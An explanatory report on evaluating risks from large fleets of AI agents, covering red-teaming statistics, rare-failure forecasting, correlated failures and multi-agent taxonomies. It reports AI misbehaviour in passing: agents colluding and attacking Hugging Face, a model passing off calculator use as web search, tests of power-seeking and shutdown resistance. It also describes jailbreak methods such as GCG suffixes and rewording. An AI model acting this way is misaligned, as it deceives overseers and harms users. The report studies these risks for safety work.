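# Evaluating the risks of large fleets of AI instances

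## What is a fleet of AI instances, and what does red-teaming one model test?

A fleet of AI instances is the full set of running AI copies that share a model, an operator or an environment. The model is the trained system, a very large file of numbers called weights that is the same on every machine that loads it. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own instructions, tools and context (the text available to it at that moment). An agent is an instance that acts through tools over many steps, for example by searching a database, editing files or sending messages.

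Suppose a telephone company answers complaints with 1,000 customer-service agents, all running on one model rented from a developer. Each agent talks to a different customer, but they all read the same help pages, write notes in the same customer records and pay refunds from the same account. The pages, records and account are a shared environment, which means that several instances can read or change them. If one agent misreads a bill and refunds £40 that the company did not owe, the fault is in one instance. But suppose an employee words a help page badly, and every agent starts refunding £40 to anyone who mentions a late bill. A manager who read only one conversation could not tell how much the company had lost in total. The badly worded page has created a fleet-level hazard, a possible harm that depends on how many instances run or on how they relate to one another.

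Which instances count as the fleet depends on the question. In the refund example, the fleet is the company's 1,000 agents, but for a flaw in the weights it is every instance of that model at every firm that uses it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can spread the high cost of training one system over millions of instances because copying it is cheap.

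### How large fleets are now

The best public figures come from the developers' own use of their models. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported figures that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released in September 2026. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the internal platform that the company uses most. An automatic monitor screened more than a billion of the agents' decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total.

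Those 30,000 agents were presumably working on many separate jobs, but OpenAI has used a comparable number on a single problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an attempt to determine whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. The group that produced its solution had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once and reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started. Agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. On a related, easier problem, nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in autumn 2026 that Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, had no evidence that the harder problem needed 10,000 agents and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well.

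Ordinary businesses run fleets too, though mostly smaller ones. Abnormal AI, an email-security company, averaged 77,800 agent investigations a day in the month to 28 October 2026, according to its *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness*. Its teams build their agents from one catalogue of tools and guidance, so an improvement to one item reaches every agent that uses it, and a mistake presumably would too.

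Most firms do not yet run large fleets of agents. In a Deloitte survey of 501 executives, which Inc. Russia reported in November 2026, only about 15% described large-scale, coordinated use of several agents, and 42% were still testing a small number. But Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the computing equipment produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. This estimate of capacity gives little indication of how many agents people will want.

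### How red-teaming works

The usual way to look for dangerous behaviour in a model is prompt-based red-teaming, which means searching for inputs that make one instance misbehave and counting how often they succeed. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and then ran the procedure themselves, so their study is a convenient example.

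The tester first chooses a harm, usually as a list of requests that a safe model should refuse. Wan and colleagues used AdvBench, a set of 520 such requests and the one that the papers in their review reused most. A person then writes the attack prompts by hand, or a program generates them. GCG, one of the two attacks in the study, automatically searches for a string of characters that makes a refusal less likely when added to the request. The tester feeds each prompt to the model, and a grader marks each reply as a success or a failure for the attacker. The grader may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained to spot harmful text, or another language model with marking instructions. Finally, the tester reports the attack success rate, the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Of the 76 papers in the review, 66 reported this rate.

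For GCG against two older open models from Meta, a human grader counted 22 successes in 520 replies from Llama-2 (4.2%) and 26 in 520 from Llama-3 (5.0%). On the same Llama-3 replies, a classifier called HarmBench gave a rate of 1.9% and OpenAI's moderation tool gave 7.7%. Much of that gap arose because the OpenAI tool looks only at the reply and wrongly flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Changing the grader could also reverse which model had the higher success rate. With a grader that scored replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5s did. The human labels came from one person, so they are only a reference point. Because the success rate can vary fourfold with the grader, multiplying it by the size of a fleet would give an unreliable estimate.

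Red-teaming is much better at finding large, repeatable flaws. The second attack in the study suppressed refusals by altering the model's internal workings instead of using a prompt. All eight automatic graders scored it 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG. A weakness that large is clear without settling the finer points of grading. Another tester can reproduce it, and the developer can repeat the test after a repair. Because every instance runs on the same weights, a flaw that one instance shows under a given prompt is present in all of them, so testing one copy tests the whole fleet for that flaw.

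The procedure also rests on assumptions, most of which fit a fleet poorly. In its basic form, an episode is one prompt and one reply. The instance meets no other agents and has no notes or memory from earlier episodes. The trials are treated as alike, and the usual margin of error on a success rate assumes that none of the 520 replies affects another. Testers do relax some of these assumptions. The papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed include attacks on agents as well as on chatbots. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the company's tests of that model, compares groups of different sizes, although the results that Understanding AI describes concern how well and how fast the groups work.

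The assumption that no other agents are present is probably the most outdated. Brown explained in interviews that OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other. Testing such a model alone doesn't reproduce the conditions it was built for.

### Five sources of fleet-level hazard

Hazards of this kind come from the number of instances, their similarity, their interactions, how long they run, and their physical embodiment. The telephone company could face all of these hazards.

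The number of instances matters even if every assumption of red-teaming holds. If an agent insults a customer once in 100,000 conversations, a test with 520 prompts will almost certainly miss it. But a company whose 1,000 agents each hold 50 conversations a day should expect an insult every two days.

The similarity between instances makes it harder to treat them as separate draws. A thousand human clerks would misunderstand a strange complaint in many different ways, and some would get it right, but a thousand copies of one model may all misunderstand it in the same way at the same time. This is correlated failure, which means that failures occur together more often than they would if they were independent.

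Agents interact as soon as one reads what another has written. Suppose one agent wrongly notes in a customer's record that the customer has a history of fraud, and the next agent treats the note as fact and refuses a refund. Each agent might still pass any test run on it alone.

How long an agent runs matters most for persistent instances, which keep memory or other state between tasks or days. After three weeks, such an agent works from instructions, notes and habits of its own that no tester saw on the first day. Embodiment matters when the company lets its agents steer repair vans or robots. A grader cannot tell from an agent's replies whether a van will stop in time, and nobody can undo a collision the way they might reverse a mistaken refund.

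These sources often combine. For instance, the agents that attacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026 were numerous, mostly copies of one another, and in constant contact.

### What the published taxonomies cover

Hammond and colleagues still give the fullest account of how agents interact, sorting failures by what the agents want and by what people want from them. Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite a shared goal, as when two of the telephone company's agents each send an engineer to the same house. In conflict, the agents have different goals and fail to cooperate. For example, a customer's own AI agent could haggle with the company's until both sides lost. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, and the standard example is sellers who act together to keep prices high.

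Seven risk factors can lead to these three failure modes, largely regardless of the agents' precise incentives.

| Risk factor | How it does harm | Some instances that Hammond and colleagues list |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents hold private information, and deceive or misjudge one another | Bargaining, deception |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their links changes the whole group's behaviour | Error propagation, homogeneity and correlated failures |
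| Selection pressures | Training, and the choices of people who deploy agents, favour bad traits | Undesirable dispositions from competition |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to each other and set off feedback loops | Cyclic behaviour, chaos, distributional shift |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or use firm commitments to threaten | Extortion, mistaken commitments |
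| Emergent agency | The group acquires an ability or a goal that no member had | Emergent capabilities, emergent goals |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents open new routes of attack | Swarm attacks, cascading security failures |

They object that AI systems are "developed and tested in isolation" even though these systems will soon interact with one another. In February 2025 this was largely a warning. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in its announcement of the work, *New Report* (2025), that most of the dynamics had not yet emerged. Fleets of 10,000 agents in steady communication make the concern much more pressing.

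The scheme is now in common use. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, now has a separate category for multi-agent risks, with the same failure modes and factors. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also draws on the scheme, and argues that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks of information between agents. That claim seems too strong, because a tester can measure how readily one agent obeys instructions hidden in a document, and the result is surely relevant to how easily a bad instruction would spread through a group.

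The taxonomy has gaps in its coverage of fleet-level hazards because of its subject. It discusses interaction at length but has only one entry on similarity, under network effects. The number of instances and how long they run have no headings of their own, and embodiment appears mainly in examples such as driving and automated warehouses. The list of factors is not presented as complete.

Two later schemes come from overlapping groups of researchers. One of them, *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, December 2025), sorts risks by the size of the group: micro for direct exchanges among roughly two to five agents, meso for dozens to hundreds, and macro for a whole system. It also proposes measurements, such as the time an error takes to reach half the agents. Including size is useful because a tester has to decide how many agents to run. The sorting is less convincing.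 Miscoordination is in the macro tier, though it can happen between two agents. The micro tier includes sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, which a test of one model can detect, yet the paper defines its subject as risks that no such test can observe. The scheme is conceptual, and the paper leaves experiments to future work.

By April 2026 the group had reclassified sycophancy as a risk that arises between one agent and its tools, memory and surroundings, rather than between agents (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, *Agentic Microphysics*, 2026). The paper also criticizes taxonomies in general, including the group's own, because a list can identify collusion as a kind of failure without showing which conditions are enough to produce it or whether it appears only above a certain number of agents.

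They propose trying to produce the failure on purpose. The researcher picks a risk, lists the local rules that might cause it (who can message whom, who sees what, the order in which agents act, what they remember), and runs a group of agents under those rules to see whether the failure appears. If it does, the researcher changes one rule at a time to find what stops it, then compares the results with records from real deployments. For the telephone company, this would mean running the same group of agents with and without access to each other's notes and counting the wrongly refused refunds in each case.

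## How does a failure too rare to see in testing become common in deployment?

If a model fails in one conversation out of a million, a developer who tests it on 10,000 conversations will almost certainly see no failures. But if people then have ten million conversations with it a day, it will fail about ten times a day. The model's failure rate is the same as it was during the test, but its exposure, the amount of use over which we count failures, is much larger.

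### The arithmetic of rare failures

Let p be the chance that one trial fails, where a trial is one conversation or one task. The trial then succeeds with a chance of 1 − p. If N trials are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If the failure rate is one in a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of producing at least one failure. The average number of failures is the number of conversations, N, times the failure rate, p.

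| True failure rate | Chance that a test of 10,000 shows any failure | Average failures in ten million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 10 |

Rates in this range occur in practice. Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of its agents' decisions, so a random sample of 10,000 decisions would have had about an 81% chance of containing no blocked ones. Some of the blocks may have been false alarms.

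Testers usually start from a test with no failures and want to know how high the failure rate could still be. The standard method is to find the failure rate p at which a test of n trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures, which means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is called the rule of three.

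A test of 10,000 conversations with no failures therefore leaves an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. At a million conversations a day, that would be 300 failures a day. The rule gives only an upper limit, so the true number may be far lower, or even zero. Drug-safety researchers, who have discussed the rule since 1975, have run into this difficulty. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, using the bound to assign a frequency can make a side effect unseen in trials look more common than it is.

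The bound also assumes that the tester would have noticed every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. If an automatic grader catches only half of a model's failures, the bound doubles, and the clean test is compatible with up to 600 failures a day.

Public test sets are much smaller than 10,000 prompts. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT test set would produce no failure 73% of the time, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). A tester would need more than 2,995 prompts to bring that chance below 5%, and the largest set the paper reviewed had 2,100.

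Volume alone is enough to produce all these failures, even if the instances never exchange messages or share files. A thousand instances that each hold 1,000 separate conversations a day will fail as often, on average, as one instance that holds all one million. This average does not depend on whether the failures are independent, although the chance of at least one failure does.

### Forecasting from a small test

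A tester would have to run and grade about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to avoid running that many by learning more from each query.

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. Jones and colleagues use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a given query produces the bad behaviour. An ordinary test records only whether each query passed or failed. A query that fails one time in 1,000 and one that fails one time in a trillion would probably both pass a single trial, but their elicitation probabilities distinguish them.

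If users ask n queries once each, the chance of at least one bad reply is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities. This is the earlier formula with a separate p for each query. The highest values often account for most of the risk. Suppose that 9,999 queries each fail one time in a billion and one query fails one time in ten. The chance of a bad reply is then about 10%, and nearly all of it comes from that one query. The more queries people send, the likelier it is that one of them is this dangerous, so the highest elicitation probability tends to rise with volume.

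Jones and colleagues forecast this rise from the ten most dangerous queries in a test. They convert each query's elicitation probability, p, to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Under the assumptions of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, the score that marks the top 1/n of queries should rise linearly with the logarithm of n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores, extend it to the number of queries in deployment, and convert the result back to a probability.

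An invented example shows how fast the risk can grow. Suppose the top 1% of queries begins at an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the top 0.1% begins at one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the scores follow a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 and then to 1.78. The worst query in 10,000 would then fail about one time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one time in 60. A tester who asked 1,000 such queries once each would probably have seen no failures.

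### How well the forecasts held

For the main experiment, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. For several Claude models, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that each query would elicit one fixed sentence of harmful information. They then used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

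Forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all settings. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been enormous, although most of the probabilities were tiny to begin with. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error because it gives the developer false reassurance. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

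The probability of one fixed sentence takes little compute to calculate, but it is a poor proxy for harmful answers in general, since a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller check, the team sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. In some cases no test query produced the keyword more than half the time, but a query in the larger set did. The method predicted this 75% of the time.

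They also tested behaviour that needs no malicious user. They wrote about 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in different jobs and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or resisting shutdown. Forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. This is encouraging, but choosing between two written options is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools.

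None of these experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment requires a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far but could not check. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) calls it reckless to extend a hand-fitted line that already fails just outside the data.

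### Measuring the rare failures directly

Later researchers have mostly tried to measure low probabilities more accurately, which would give forecasts a more reliable starting point. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on the 313 StrongREJECT requests, sampling 10,000 replies per request from each model. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most predictable reply, but 74% harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

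Sampling ten thousand replies per request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered the internal workings of a copy of the model to make harmful replies more common, sampled from the copy, and then corrected for the change. If the copy is 1,000 times more likely than the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. The results matched the estimates from sampling the original model directly, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

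Angell and colleagues then tested the forecasting idea by using their estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70%. The predictions were good, but the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, so the test provides almost no evidence about extrapolating by a factor of a million. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and the researchers tried it only on single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering.

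ALE also makes failures more common before estimating their original rate. It does this for fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular use, by reversing the change that this training made to their word choices. In the paper's tests, 2,000 direct runs per model typically showed no failure.

Outsiders who cannot see the weights can also approach a rare failure in steps, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. A tester might keep the worst tenth of a set of prompts, generate variations on them, and keep the worst tenth again. Three such steps reach a one-in-1,000 event. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers could estimate the chance of extremely long replies, including from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the probabilities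 do not estimate how often the failure happens in real use.

### Do users resemble the test?

All these calculations assume that the test queries are a fair sample of what people will ask, and no formula can correct for a test that leaves out wordings that make failure much more likely. Small differences in wording can matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, a new wording raised Llama-3.1-8B's chance of a harmful reply from about one in eight million to 28%.

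The best remedy is to sample real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an older OpenAI model and had a newer one write the next reply. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the forecasts with the actual rates after release. The forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

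The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The team forecast that the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 cases per 100,000, but later found a rate of 35.2. Most of the error arose because the simulation did not match the live system closely enough. If the match had been perfect, changes in what users asked would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5.

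This seems fairly reassuring for a routine upgrade, where people go on using the model much as before. It is less reassuring for a model that can do new things and attracts new uses. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though they did better where rates changed substantially. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so its success is little evidence of how well it would predict one-in-a-million failures.

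Attackers are a harder case because they search for weaknesses instead of asking questions at random. Someone who tries 25 wordings may find the one that works 28% of the time, and an estimate based on ordinary users' queries would then be far too low. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers do not adapt to the model's replies. Red-teaming that deliberately searches for failures is therefore still necessary, though it sometimes finds prompts that no ordinary user would type.

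An attacker can also repeat one request many times. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) both use a few attempts per request to predict the results of a great many. Both account for some requests being much harder to break than others. In one simulation in the second paper, a single attempt succeeds about 9% of the time on average. If every request had that chance, 100 attempts on each would break nearly all of them. With the variation the simulation assumes, 100 attempts on each would break only about 74%. Using the average for every request would therefore overstate how many an attacker can break by repeating them.

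### How many of the failures matter?

Many rare failures are harmless, so a loose definition of failure can make the expected number look alarming. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) therefore reports expected failures under three definitions. The strictest counts only harmful replies, the next adds replies that should have been refusals, and the broadest adds gibberish. A developer who forecasts ten failures a day should state which definition the forecast uses.

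The remedy is to count serious failures separately. The average total cost is the more useful measure when each failure costs little, as a mistaken refund does, but the chance of at least one failure matters more when a single one could be disastrous. If one in 1,000 failures does serious harm, those ten failures a day produce one serious failure every 100 days on average, and the chance of at least one within a year is about 97%.

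## Do instances of the same model fail together?

If each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of failing on any given day, the fleet averages ten failures a day, whether or not the agents fail together. If they fail independently, about ten fail every day, and the company can assign a few employees to clean up after them. But the agents might instead all fail at once, on the one day in a hundred that brings something none of them can handle. The company may then run smoothly for months before losing its whole service for a day.

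If agents fail independently in one fleet and all on the same days in another, but each agent in both fleets fails on about one day in 100, a tester who watches one agent can't tell which fleet it belongs to. Watching for longer only makes the estimate of 1% more precise. The tester has to watch at least two agents over the same days. Two agents from the first fleet both fail on about one day in 10,000, and two from the second on about one day in 100.

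Two models can have the same red-teaming score and still show this same difference. Suppose one model always fails on the same 1% of prompts and no others, while a second fails 1% of the time on every prompt. A test that tries each prompt once gives both models a failure rate of about 1%. But if 1,000 instances receive the same prompt, either all or none of the first model's instances will fail, compared with about ten of the second's. Running each prompt many times would distinguish the two models, so single-model testing can reveal this kind of correlation, as long as the tester knows which prompts or documents many instances will share.

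### How correlation changes the number of failures

To calculate how much the number of failures varies, count each instance as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. With a failure rate of p, the variance of one instance's count is p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of these N variances plus a covariance for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of instances. If any two instances have a correlation of ρ, each covariance is ρp(1 − p), and the variance of the number of failures is

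Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The square root of this is the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average. For 1,000 instances with a 1% failure rate, the standard deviation is about 3 failures when ρ is 0 and about 100 when ρ is 1. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 10, because the correlation adds to the variance for each of the nearly one million ordered pairs of instances.

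Dividing N by the factor in square brackets gives the effective number of independent instances:

N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

A fleet's effective number of instances is the number of independent instances whose failure rate would vary as much as the fleet's. With 1,000 instances and a correlation of 0.01 between their failures, the effective number is about 91. Expanding the fleet to 10,000 instances raises it only to 99, and no fleet with that correlation can exceed 100. A tester who runs 1,000 copies under the same conditions may therefore learn little more about the failure rate than they would from 91 independent trials.

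### How similarly copies behave

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several cases of agents making the same choice without being told to. In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, agents could write about anything, but several of them, across several runs, titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

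Similar choices also led to similar failures. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, even though they could message each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players do better if they all cooperate but each is tempted to defect, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which lowered their scores.

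A repeated branch name does little harm, and these examples are striking but don't show how often agents behave alike. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. That is probably right for agents at different companies, but it is less reassuring for 1,000 customer-service agents that share the same model, instructions and help pages. Anthropic also links price collusion and a flooded job queue to this conformity, although those failures also depend on how the agents interact.

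### When similar behaviour does harm

Similar behaviour can be useful if the agents are right. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), Ross, So and colleagues simulate a market where agents trade one share, whose price should follow its true value. They split each agent's action into two parts. The helpful, corrective part depends on the gap between price and value. If a share worth $120 sells for $100, for example, the $20 gap leads an agent to buy. The non-corrective part is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent price trend or a gloomy news story, and it isn't necessarily a mistake.

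When the non-corrective parts are independent, one agent's extra buying tends to cancel another's extra selling. When they are correlated, some of the extra buying remains however many agents trade. The variance of the average non-corrective action among N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance for one agent and ρ is the average correlation between pairs. This is the earlier formula rewritten for an average, with σ² in place of p(1 − p). The first term shrinks as more agents join. The second doesn't depend on N, so it sets a floor under the variance.

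To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap, the price trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They averaged five answers from each model to each scenario, removed the part that the gap explained, and correlated what was left for all 21 pairs of models. The floor, which is the variance that remains however many models are averaged, was 0.010, about half the single-model variance of 0.021. By this estimate, averaging even a very large number of such models reduces the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

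Pairs of more capable models were more correlated. Two factors together explained 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs: the pair's average score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and whether the models shared a provider. The figure was about 48% when MMLU-Pro scores were replaced with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. Capability was a significant predictor both times, but a shared provider was not.

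The evidence that capability causes the correlation is fairly weak. Each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs provide much less evidence than 21 independent observations would. The non-corrective parts also include reasonable reactions to trends and analysts' views. Strong models may agree partly because they all understand the scenario, while weaker ones answer erratically. Averaging five answers also removes some random variation, so two individual agents would probably be less alike than the averages are.

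The researchers then ran markets of 100 rounds in which the true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Each market mixed agents from one of three models with "noise traders" who bought and sold at random, in varying proportions. Every agent received a noisy but honest estimate of the true value. The tracking error, the average distance between price and value, fell steadily as AI agents replaced noise traders. With only AI agents, it was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini was the least capable of the three on general tests, but it did best here because it traded most aggressively on the gap between price and value.

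False information reversed the benefit in a second set of markets, where every agent received eight comments each round with the claim that the estimate was 25–30% too high and an instruction to trade on a lower figure. The tracking error rose with the share of AI agents, and in markets without noise traders it was five to seven times as high as in markets with only noise traders. 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini. When the agents instead received eight harmless, mixed comments, the figure was 100% for all three models.

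This is good evidence that a shared falsehood can turn a helpful fleet into a harmful one. It is weaker evidence that correlation between models caused the harm, because the researchers gave every agent the same lie. Testing one agent with those comments would have shown that it was gullible, but not how far the price would move in a whole market of gullible agents. The honest-information runs used five random repetitions per condition, and the false-information runs used only three. Ross and colleagues tested a simplified market for a single asset, and they say it is unknown whether other domains would behave the same way.

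### Measuring the worst days

The correlation between failures also doesn't show how many agents could fail at once. Suppose each agent in a fleet of 1,000 has no chance of failing on half of all days, chosen at random, and a 2% chance on the others. A second fleet of the same size has about ten independent failures on ordinary days but loses every agent on one day in 10,000. Both fleets have an average failure rate of 1% and a correlation of about 0.01, but the first will rarely lose more than 35 agents in a day.

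Bank regulators face a similar problem with loans that rarely default but may all default together. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary monograph by two Federal Reserve authors, therefore measure a fleet's risk by its expected shortfall. This is the average harm in the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. They apply it to the harm per agent across the whole fleet, so that harms which average out don't count as fleet-wide risk. Applied to the number of failures in the four invented fleets, it gives:

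| Fleet of 1,000, each averaging ten failures a day | Correlation | Average failures on the worst 5% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Agents fail independently | 0 | 17 |
| Failure rate is 0% on half of days and 2% on the rest | about 0.01 | 28 |
| All fail on one day in 10,000, otherwise independently | about 0.01 | 19 |
| All fail on one day in 100, none otherwise | 1 | 200 |

The measure clearly separates the first and last fleets. But it makes the fleet that collapses one day in 10,000 look safer than the fleet whose rate switches between 0% and 2%, because a 5% cutoff averages the rare collapse with many ordinary days. A company that fears a total collapse would have to use a much smaller cutoff, and it would have little or no data on days that rare.

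Nagaraj and Lee show that when agents share an exposure, such as a bad update to their common model, adding agents cannot push this measure below a certain level. In their numerical example, a shared shock occurs in 3% of episodes and causes one unit of harm per agent. Each agent also does 0.15 units of unrelated harm on average, so the expected harm per agent is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. In a very large fleet, the worst 5% of episodes include all the shocks, so three-fifths of those episodes contain a shock. The expected shortfall, which is the average harm per agent in those episodes, is therefore 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. Adding agents brings the unrelated harm per agent closer to its average of 0.15 but does not reduce the 0.6 caused by shared shocks.

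The arithmetic is correct, but it uses invented inputs because nobody has measured how often a fleet of AI agents suffers a shared shock. Estimating that rate is harder than calculating the shortfall from it.

### Does mixing models help?

An obvious remedy is to divide the fleet among different models. Suppose the company whose agents all fail one day in 100 switched half of them to an unrelated model that fails equally often. It would lose 500 agents on about two days in 100 and all 1,000 on one day in 10,000. The average would still be ten failures a day, but on most of the bad days half the agents would keep working. The benefit depends on the two models failing independently, or nearly so.

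Engineers tested that assumption on human programmers in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. If three versions each fail independently one time in 1,000, the majority fails about three times in a million.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program for an anti-missile system, then ran each version on a million test cases. Of the 27 versions, 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 cases of shared failure.

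Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so separating the programmers had not prevented these faults.

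The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson said that N-version programming might still work. Some of the method's supporters attacked the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing the result inaccurately.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. The study combined 23 models, five agent programs and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting versions passed the entry test. Two or more of these versions failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures substantially, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups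 of three had no failures.

That benefit was uneven, which the average doesn't show. Voting worked perfectly for about two-thirds of the groups and hardly at all for the rest, presumably because many versions contained the same mistake. These 5,452 groups accounted for all the remaining failures, about 416 per group. Only 429 cases produced shared failures, so most of these groups must have failed on nearly all of those cases. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had instead blamed the programmers' misunderstandings, but in both experiments the versions tended to fail in the same difficult places.

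A broader study found a smaller benefit from voting. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the gain was less than 30% of what independent failures would have given. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the style of prompt, so giving copies of one model differently worded instructions is probably a poor substitute for using another model.

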